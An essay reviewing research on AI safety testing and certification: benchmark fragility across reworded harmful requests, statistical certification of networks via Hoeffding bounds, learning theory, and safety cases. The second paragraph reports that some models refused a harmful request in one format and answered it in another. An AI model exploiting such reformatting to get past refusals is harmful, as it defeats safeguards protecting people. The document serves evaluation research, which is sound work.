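*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators who rely on AI benchmarks are copying car crash tests without the theory that makes those tests informative. Engineers understand how speed and construction affect a crash, so they can infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for a language model's answers.

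To show the difference, they took 160 harmful requests and wrote each in 20 ways that kept its content but changed the formatting or the instructions around it. They sent these to 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, which produced 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between wordings, and for one it varied by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

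This is strong evidence against relying on a score from a single wording. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks can't support any safety claim, because testers can use many wordings and include the variation in their uncertainty budget. The study also used an automatic judge and did not test the largest commercial models. But benchmarks still fall short of crash tests, because a crash engineer can explain why a lower speed is safer, while a tester who has measured the effect of 20 wordings doesn't know what effect another will have.

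Stanovsky and colleagues would keep humans involved in high-risk decisions and require clear warnings for lower-risk uses. Human supervision resembles the doctors' role in the first insulin trials, but it works only if the supervisor has the time and knowledge to notice an error.

Gadi Perl, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before any testing. The developer would then make many small random changes to sample inputs and record how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer. If those values follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the developer can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The procedure needs no access to the network's weights, so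 an outside body could repeat it.

Setting the limit in advance matches good practice in the engineering cases, and a repeat test could show that a certificate is wrong. But the method may not be accurate enough for rare failures. Its estimates were within 1% for small networks whose exact failure rates were known. In one test on a language model, they were off by up to 0.17 percentage points, or 1,700 in a million. That error is acceptable for the failure rate of about 6% in that test, but the result gives little evidence that the method could check a limit of one in a million.

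The last step of the method averages results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. To reduce that margin to m with 95% confidence, the inequality requires

n ≥ ln 20 / (2m²)

When m is one in a million, n is about 1.5 trillion inputs, 500,000 times as many as the direct test with no failures requires. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Their example, an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, illustrates the procedure but does not certify a real system.

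They also state that a certificate would cover random variation but not deliberate attacks, and would be void for inputs outside the agreed range. The bell-curve assumption often fails when researchers add typing errors to a language model's input, and the formal guarantee then fails too. Certification without access to a system's internals is therefore most plausible for a narrow system with well-understood inputs, such as a camera with a known type of noise, and least plausible for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

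Simon and colleagues hope, more ambitiously, that a theory of learning could provide rigorous foundations for safety work. They argue that it's hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables and mechanisms that matter. Such a theory would address Stanovsky's objection, because if theorists knew which variables control a harmful behaviour, regulators could choose tests that cover them and statisticians could say what population their samples represent.

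That is an aim for future research, though, and the theory has so far succeeded with quantities such as sharpness and learning rates. A more realistic first step would be a theory of one narrow behaviour in one family of models, tested by blind predictions as the models grow. Such a theory could reduce the amount of testing needed long before it could replace testing altogether.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers who write safety cases still have to rely mainly on observed behaviour. For example, OpenAI lists targeted evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and replayed conversations among the evidence in its pre-release reviews.
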